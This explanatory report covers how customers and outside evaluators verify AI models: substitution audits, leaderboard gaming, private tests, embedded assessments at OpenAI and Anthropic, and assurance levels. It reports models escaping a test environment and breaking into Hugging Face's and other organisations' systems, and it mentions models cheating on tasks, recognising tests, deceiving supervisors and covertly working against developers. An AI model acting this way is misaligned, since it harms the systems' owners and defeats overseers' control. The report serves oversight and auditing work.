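Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, do this with obscure facts. For example, when they asked GPT-5.4 for the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane, it consistently answered 126°C. A wrong answer that the real model gives every time may be even more useful than a correct one, because other models are unlikely to make the same mistake. The auditor collects a few hundred such questions, keeps those that the trusted endpoint answers consistently, and puts them to the reseller.

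Even the real model sometimes changes its answers, so the auditor first measures how often this happens and takes a cautious upper estimate, p₀. If the reseller gives k different answers to n questions, the auditor calculates

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

and flags the endpoint if the result is below 0.05. With 200 questions and p₀ = 5%, the auditor would expect at most about ten different answers from an honest reseller and would flag it at 16.

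KBF detected all 155 complete substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price range. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of endpoints that served the claimed model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, excluding question preparation. Partial substitution was harder to detect. Depending on the pair of models, the substitute had to answer between 15% and 55% of requests before KBF detected it 95% of the time.

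Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six real reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. On one platform, the model sold as Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48% of the questions differently from the real model, while repeated answers from the real model differed on only 4%. Across seven platforms that offered Opus at two prices, KBF flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. The test doesn't show why the answers differed, but customers considering a discount should probably take the pattern seriously.

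With IRIS, the method in Zhang, Zhang and Qin's paper, the auditor instead asks the model for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way, such as favouring certain digits. The auditor collects examples from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to recognise replies that would be unusual for the claimed model.

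IRIS can also estimate how often the provider uses the substitute:

share = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f is the share of the provider's replies that look unusual, a is the share for the real model and q is the share for the substitute. If f is 20%, a is 5% and q is 55%, the provider is using the substitute for about 30% of requests, since (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.30.

Tests on 17 commercial models found that when a substitute answered 30% of 80 requests, IRIS detected it with an average probability of 0.85. Its false-alarm rate was 0.017. The average detection probability excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were closely related models, and a dishonest provider might choose a cheaper related model as the substitute.

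Fang and colleagues also tested IRIS, to compare it with their own method, and got four false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints. Each team chose its own models and settings and has a reason to favour its own tool. An independent comparison would help customers more than another test by either team.

#### When the developer changes the model

Neither KBF nor IRIS can show that a closed-model developer has switched models behind its own endpoint. Both use that endpoint as the reference, so the reference changes when the developer switches models. If the developer moved to a cheaper model, a reseller that honestly supplied it would still pass the audit. A customer can save a set of answers and ask the same questions again later, but different answers show only that something has changed, not whether the developer has moved to a cheaper model, improved the old one or edited the system prompt.

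A developer that wants its customers to be able to check which model they are using could give an auditor access to each model once, in advance, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. The auditor trains an add-on that makes the model use a secret set of words more often when it summarises its reasoning for the user. Later, the auditor can count those words to check which model wrote a summary. But this doesn't prove which model wrote the answer, because the provider could use one model for the summary and another for the answer.

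Attested hardware is more robust, and it can certify both which model is running and how it was trained. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, running the model this way reduced the chip's text output per second by less than 3%. That slowdown seems manageable, but the provider has to agree to install the system, and someone has to confirm which weights the signed report refers to.

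A provider can also make the service worse without changing the model, for instance by having it reason for less time. IRIS excludes this case because a reseller that charges by the token gains nothing from shorter reasoning, but a company that charges a flat monthly fee does. Its customers might notice only that the work had got worse, and they need some way of measuring the work to notice even that.

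### Is it good enough for my work?

Buyers often start with public rankings, which AI companies have reason to game. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and submit only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries in the period the paper covers.

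This raises scores even when none of the versions is really better. A score depends on a limited number of votes, so ten identical models will get slightly different scores by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. In a simulation from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival.

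An accurate overall score can also hide differences in the skill a buyer needs. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software firm that looked only at the overall score would have chosen the weaker model for its work.

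#### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, has also tried giving models its own employees' tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why benchmark scores differ from performance at work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and tend to compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models specifically for them. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as employees do, and Epoch judges the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met about 65% of the criteria.

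Epoch ran the test again in November with six models, including newer versions of both. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's own benchmark index.

The result comes from one organisation with unusual work, and another buyer might find the gap smaller or reversed. A model can also be worth paying for without matching an employee, if someone checks and finishes its work. But the 17-point gap is a good reason for buyers to run their own tests, because they could hardly have predicted it from the public index.

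#### Right once, or right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model gets a question right on one try. A business that sends the same kind of request thousands of times also needs to know whether the model is consistently right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and related versions.

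A small error rate, compounded over several answers, gives roughly this result. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97^4). The questions were chosen partly because a leading model would be expected to get them right, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary office work. Failures to see what was in a picture caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that uses a model only on text has less to fear than one that uses it to read photographs of damaged cars.

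### Building a private test

A customer's own test can be simple. Suppose a small firm wants to know whether a model can answer its clients' tax questions. The firm takes 100 questions that clients have already asked, including awkward ones, and removes private details. Before looking at the model's answers, it writes down what each answer must contain and which mistakes would make it unacceptable. It then tests the product as its clients would use it, with the same system prompt and documents, and asks each question several times in slightly different words. An experienced adviser grades the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Including some answers from the firm's own staff helps, because staff may make mistakes too.

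The test needs many questions to show small differences between models. If one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and another gets 85, the standard error of the difference is nearly five percentage points, so the gap could easily be luck. The firm would need about 350 questions for that gap to be twice its standard error, though somewhat fewer may be enough if both models answer the same questions. Rare mistakes are even harder to measure. If a model makes no serious mistakes in 100 answers, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%.

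Most of the cost of testing is people's time. If each question takes 15 minutes to prepare, 100 questions take 25 hours. If an adviser then spends five minutes grading each answer from three models, that takes another 25 hours, and grading repeated answers takes longer. The models' replies can be very cheap by comparison. Mei and colleagues paid about $30 for nearly 144,000 replies, although these were mostly short and from inexpensive models. An AI agent that works for hours on each task will cost a lot more.

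A rougher test can still be useful. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one researcher picked three tasks from the group's work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI agent to do it alone. Three tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they may be enough to rule out a model that clearly does the job badly.

AI can also do some of the testing. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) used AI agents to build exams for work tasks because such tests are expensive to write and keep up to date. A firm that does this should still have someone who knows the job check the questions and a sample of the grades. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious flaw in a grader.

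The firm should keep the test private, as CAISI does with PortBench. The provider of a closed model will receive the questions when the firm runs the test, but the firm can keep the marking scheme to itself and check whether its contract lets the provider train on its data. With an open-weight model, the firm can run the whole test on its own machines. The firm can repeat the test whenever the provider announces a new version or the service seems to have got worse.

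### Harms that a satisfied customer won't look for

Customers test whether a model does what they want, but many of the harms people worry about fall on someone else. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose ten people from 1,000 applicants, and the model unfairly marks down older ones. The employer may still get ten excellent recruits and be very happy with the model. The rejected applicants could complain, but they can't see how the model treated anyone else.

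The employer could investigate quite easily by submitting the same applications with different ages and comparing the results, since it already has the applications and access to the model. But it has little commercial reason to do so unless it fears a lawsuit or bad publicity.

Some customers want a model to do harm. A fraudster who buys access to a model to write convincing messages to pensioners is unlikely to report its success as a fault. Harm can also fall on people who have no dealings with the model, such as the children whose abuse images David Thiel found through a public dataset, or the owners of a computer system that someone else's AI agent breaks into. A customer who is happy with the model's work has no reason to search its training data, and usually can't if the developer hasn't published it.

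A careful customer can still miss a change that matters to other people. Cai and colleagues warn that compressing or fine-tuning a model might affect its safety or introduce biases. The firm's tax test might give the same score before and after such a change, because it contains no questions about how to hurt someone and doesn't vary the client's race or age.

Customers are unlikely to detect very rare failures, even when they care about such failures. Suppose 10,000 customers each send a model 1,000 requests, and one reply in a million gives dangerous medical advice. There will be about ten such replies, but each customer has only about a 0.1% chance of getting one. A customer who does get one will probably take it for a one-off error. The company that runs the service has all ten in its logs and can much more easily notice that they have something in common.

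## What do evaluators gain when a company lets them inside?

A customer can test a model only after it goes on sale. By then the company's staff may have been using it for months to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. If something went wrong in that time, the evidence is in records that customers never see. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began showing some of these records to a few outside evaluators.

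### What outsiders miss

AI companies had invited outside testers before, but usually gave them online access to a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too little. First, some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. For example, the model might tamper with its successor's training. Second, other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as what staff do when a model misbehaves, and testers can't learn these from the model's answers. Third, models may recognise that they are being tested.

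Several incidents in 2026 involved models that no customer could have tested. In July, OpenAI's internal models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests because the test environments were badly set up. The company had not noticed at first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators can't judge such risks without seeing which tasks and permissions a company gives its models and how it supervises them.

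Internal records can also explain why a model has a fault. If a model cheats on programming tasks, a customer can measure how often. Someone with the training records may be able to see when the cheating began, whether the grading system rewarded it, and whether staff knew about it before the release. Most of what an evaluator gains inside the company is therefore outside-the-box access, meaning access to records like these rather than to the model's internals. The experiments described earlier tested access to the internals, with mixed results, so they are little evidence of how valuable the records are.

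### Why companies hold back

Companies worry most about trade secrets. An evaluator working on site may learn about research plans and training methods, and also how good engineers approach a problem, which a company can't redact from a report. Charnock and colleagues add that visitors may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and that employees may tell them things they haven't told their own managers. Evaluators would probably consider what employees tell them the best reason to be on site.

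Access can also help someone copy or steal a model. Goyal and colleagues note that a competitor who can only ask a model questions can already use the answers to train a rival, which is known as distillation. An evaluator's stolen login could do more damage if it gave access to the model's internals, because an attacker might then be able to take the weights, remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor. The records can also include customers' private conversations.

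An assessment is worth little if it cannot embarrass the AI company that pays for it, but a frank account of the company's faults may become evidence in a lawsuit against it. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them, so companies that take part are at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk but accept that developers will largely have to live with it.

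Security is a good reason to control how evaluators work, but a weak reason to keep them out. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank and can read its systems but not change them. In American patent cases, reviewers read the other side's source code on that side's secured computers and may not take copies away. An AI company can do the same, and Charnock and colleagues argue that this is safer than sending an evaluator login details over the internet.

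### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in led to one of the first attempts at this kind of access. In July and August 2026, researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only outside investigation of the incident. It had tight limits:

- Three researchers spent six days on it, or 18 working days between them.
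- They could investigate only seven questions, which they had agreed with OpenAI beforehand.
- They could not put questions to the main model involved.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

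Not having the model seriously limited the investigators. They had to infer the causes from transcripts of what had already happened. Transcripts are much weaker evidence than the experiments they could have run with the model, recreating the situation and changing one detail at a time to see whether it still tried to break out.

Being in the building still let the investigators ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were reading, and request a more complete set of transcripts when they noticed gaps. A reader of a company's own incident report can do neither, and may not realise that anything is missing.

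### The September pledges

In September 2026, with the incident still in the news, the heads of several AI companies backed embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company was "unilaterally committing" to them and promised an ongoing arrangement instead of a single visit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

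The people who would do the evaluating quickly wrote down what they thought such promises should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions, here in shortened form:

1. Evaluators control what they write. AI companies don't own them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
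2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under. The company may redact material for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators can talk freely to the company's board.
4. The company doesn't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive them.
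5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors four days later. They included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is common practice for security bugs, because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding such as "the company didn't follow its own safety policy", which attackers can't use.

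By October the two sides were arguing over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another.

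An employee who watches for leaks will also see which staff talk to the evaluators, so staff with something awkward to report may decide not to report it.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the agreements' terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table omits another METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring systems.

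| Evaluator | What it will study | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, snapshots from training, relevant training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour, and some of the researchers involved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far | Snapshots from that run, and records of what the model did in training and in tests |
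| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, their unedited written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | How to monitor and debug training | The models' internals |

No customer could get any of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports a team of six people for four months. If they work full-time, that is about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce has six weeks from early December and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

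#### Who decides what the public learns

Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second phrase covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce may tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redaction only for the reasons it lists.

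Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. If it found that such a model deceived its supervisors ten times as often as the released one, it could tell OpenAI, and the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public would hear only about the released model. This is a major concession, because internal models are one of the main reasons to send evaluators inside.

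Apollo has somewhat better terms. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If the removed information includes evidence for Apollo's conclusions, Apollo may explain how removing it affects those conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

Apollo has to treat conversations differently from documents. If an employee mentions over lunch that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule makes sense because casual remarks are often wrong, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of facts that employees know but nobody has recorded.

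These rights to describe the limits of an assessment matter because a reader who knows that OpenAI refused a request can draw conclusions from the refusal. Financial auditors have formal rules for this, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to adopt them. If a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should assume that it would have counted against the company.

#### Is it what Altman promised?

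Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation.

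Von Arx added that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that an employee who had no Slack and could talk only to colleagues on an approved list would hardly feel like an employee. The messages matter because they record what people thought at the time, before anyone knew an outsider would ask.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because the evaluators' access is deep in a few places but lacks the breadth of an employee's, which lets people stumble on things they weren't looking for.

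Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

The argument got sharper within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* also reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

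Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But a clean result from one part of one model's training would not answer Apollo's question, which is whether a model could work against its developer. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions, and the public knows about the dispute while the assessment is still going on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluation might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

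Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators whatever they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. OpenAI's terms reverse that default. Transluce can request more access, OpenAI decides, and Transluce then reports what it asked for and what it got. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. An evaluator who leaves after six weeks doesn't know what happens later.

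### A finding without its evidence

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026, gives a better idea of what inside access can produce. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

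Outsiders could have measured part of this by testing each public model as it came out. They could not have seen the models that Anthropic had not released, or worked out how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from more staff and chips. People worry about AI's contribution in particular. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

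METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and found that it understated the acceleration. Embedded evaluation is meant to catch errors like this, because readers could not check the report themselves and Anthropic had an obvious interest in a reassuring answer.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up too. That reason is hard to dismiss, because if some way of using AI makes research go twice as fast, a description of it is the best evidence of the danger and would also help competitors do the same. A better contract won't remove this overlap, and someone with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that it can lead to arguments and redactions.

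So readers have to take much of the evidence behind METR's conclusion on trust. They have some reason to trust it, because METR publicly contradicted the company whose data it was using. They would have more reason if a second evaluator had seen the same evidence and reached its own view, which is one purpose of the AI Evaluator Forum's second condition. A company can also show the full version to a small group that has no use for its secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

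### Four levels of assurance

When a company says outside experts reviewed its safety practices, those experts may have spent two weeks chatting with a model or three years reading the company's email. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these reviews. Each level describes how much the auditors saw for themselves and how dishonest the company would have to be to fool them.

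| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors get | What they can catch | What can still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of the system, plus the company's statements and documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
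| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Direct evidence on the areas they sample, and the company's detailed safety arguments, which they check | Negligence; policies that staff don't follow; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of all models, training data, detailed logs, any employee, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
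| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues stress that these cost figures are loose guesses. Even if the actual costs are several times higher, they are small for companies that, according to Reuters, are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. Qualified people are probably harder to find than the money.

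The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most at the moment. At AAL-1, an auditor relies largely on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor might rerun the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure, and would also check that the audited model is the one customers get.

AAL-2 still relies on sampling. Suppose a company has 20 teams and one hides its test failures. An auditor who picks five teams at random has a 25% chance of including that one. If the company picks the five, the chance may be zero. At this level, auditors have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

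Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. The new agreements with OpenAI seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo and METR will have the kind of direct evidence that AAL-2 requires, but only on narrow questions, while an AAL-2 audit would cover much more of the company. The Slack messages that Von Arx missed aren't included until AAL-3.

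Nobody can yet carry out the top two levels in full. AAL-3 would need, among other things, reliable accounts of how a company used its computing power, so that auditors could notice an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases where the parties expect each other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

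### Testing a model neither side can see

Much of the trouble over access arises because the company wants to keep its model weights secret and the auditor its test questions.

A secure computing environment could protect both. It uses a trusted execution environment, the sealed area on a chip described earlier. A test would go roughly like this:

1. The chip sends both sides a signed report of the exact program it is about to run. Each side checks that the program will not reveal its secrets.
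2. The company sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions, both encrypted.
3. The chip decrypts them inside the sealed area, and the model answers the questions there.
4. Only what the two sides have agreed on leaves the chip, such as a final score.

The company never learns the questions and the auditor never receives the weights. In principle, the same arrangement would let an auditor search a private training dataset for test questions without either side handing over its data. It would also prevent the company from spotting a test and substituting better answers, which the dishonest developer did in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

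Brundage and colleagues report one trial of the idea. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, tested its PySyft system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA H100 chips, but only with small models not in commercial use. The trial is evidence that the method can work, but it gives little idea of how slow or awkward a full evaluation of a leading model would be, particularly one in which the model runs for hours with outside tools.

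Larger trials would settle the question of speed, but other problems would remain. Sealed hardware can confirm which weights the auditor tested, but not that the company uses the same weights for its customers or staff, unless it runs those services on sealed hardware as well.

It is also hard to decide what information should leave the chip. If the auditor receives only a score, the company's secrets are safe, but a model that cheats can get the same score as a capable one. Someone has to read transcripts of what the model did to tell them apart. The more transcripts the auditor reads, the more the auditor learns about the model, and the less protected the company's secrets are.

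An auditor who uses a sealed chip must also know what to test before the test begins. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had to ask what their data meant and then request more of it. Evaluators can't get such explanations from a sealed chip, or learn from it whether a manager ignored an engineer's concern. But the chip can run routine tests, which leaves evaluators more time to talk to staff and read documents.

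### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Experts told Reuters they were worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A company can benefit from this choice by inviting back the organisations it found easiest to work with. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Governments have a similar power over the international inspectors who visit their nuclear plants. Screening is reasonable as long as companies don't use it to exclude the evaluators most likely to cause them trouble, but it would be hard to prove that a company had done so.

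Money is the more familiar problem. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. This gives Transluce one less reason to go easy on OpenAI, but it must find funding elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues would let companies pay their auditors at the lower levels if the payment is disclosed, but would require another source of payment from AAL-3 upwards.

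Goodfire has the closest commercial ties of the four. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to make improvements, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should count it as help for the developer, not as an audit.

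Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming. METR has investigated OpenAI, assessed Anthropic and is now going back to OpenAI. An evaluator who already knows a company's systems wastes less time. These repeat arrangements also mean that a few organisations do most of this work and need the goodwill of the same two companies to continue. If those companies also stopped evaluators from working at both at once, even fewer evaluators would be available.

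Evaluators also take jobs at AI companies, and company staff become evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions. In American banking, some senior examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they have supervised.

Some of the people proposing more auditing would do that work themselves. Staff from Apollo, METR and Transluce were among the many contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper, and Transluce's chief executive signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Their arguments may be sound, and few other people know the subject as well, but readers should take into account their interest in more auditing.

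So far, these ties have not kept evaluators quiet. METR contradicted Anthropic's own report, and Apollo complained about OpenAI in public less than three weeks after the start of its pilot was announced. But an organisation that depends on an invitation may ask for less than it needs, and outsiders won't know that it held back.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

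## Does public scrutiny lead companies to fix what is found?

When an evaluator finds a fault in a closed model, only the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw the product. Supporters of openness expect publicity, or the fear of it, to push developers to take these steps. Economic theory gives some reason to expect this, but AI companies have so far behaved rather differently from the companies in the theory.

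### Why silence should count against a company

Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, separately explained why companies might reveal the quality of their products even if no law required it. A seller with a good product gains by proving it. Buyers then suspect any seller who proves nothing, which gives the next-best seller a reason to disclose as well.

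Suppose five AI developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can either prove it to buyers or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers pay more for a safer model, and they assume every silent developer has the average score of the silent group.

| Round | Silent developers | Score buyers assume | Who now discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
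| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

The developer with a score of 60 gains nothing by disclosing at first, because buyers already assume that a silent developer scores 60. Once the two best developers have disclosed, buyers lower that assumption to 40, and the developer gains by disclosing its score. In the end only the worst developer is silent, and buyers can work out its score anyway. From then on, a developer can raise its price only by making its model safer.

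Now suppose that disclosure costs 25, in the same units as the scores. A developer discloses only if

score − 25 > average score of the silent group

The best developer still discloses, because it would be left with 75, more than the 60 buyers assume for a silent developer. The developer with 80 would be left with only 55, so it waits. But once the best developer leaves the silent group, the group's average falls to 50, and the developer with 80 now does better by disclosing. The average then falls to 40. The developer with 60 would be left with 35 if it disclosed, so it stays silent along with the developers at 20 and 40. Buyers assume 40 for all three, which is too low for the developer at 60 and too high for the one at 20.

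More developers would disclose if it cost less. The developer with 60 would also disclose at a cost of 15, and the one with 40 would do so at a cost below 10. Shared standard tests could reduce the cost of measuring safety, but other costs are harder to reduce. Publishing training data makes a developer easier to sue, as Zingg and colleagues point out, and publishing methods helps competitors.

### Where AI does not fit the theory

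The theory assumes that companies can't lie. If they could lie without consequences, all five developers would claim a score of 100, buyers would ignore the claims, and everyone would be back at 60. AI companies risk lawsuits and embarrassment if they lie, but buyers can check few of their claims. Before a closed model is released, safety claims rest almost entirely on the company's own tests or on assessors it chooses. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says safety claims in general rest entirely on such tests, which goes too far, since CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without asking permission.

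A company can also mislead buyers with a true statement. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, warn against testing a model only before or only after the developer adds its safeguards. For example, if a company truthfully reported that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, buyers would still not know how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals. Bowen and colleagues found that leading companies rarely tested both versions.

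Buyers also have to notice when a company says nothing. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent before another player guessed it. When the first player stayed silent, the second tended to guess too high. If buyers in the example made an extreme version of this mistake and always assumed 60, disclosure would stop after the first round.

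Many AI companies stay silent about safety. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Only four products in the index had a system card (a developer's published report on testing and safety) written for the agent itself. If buyers treated a missing system card as a bad sign, more developers would probably have published one.

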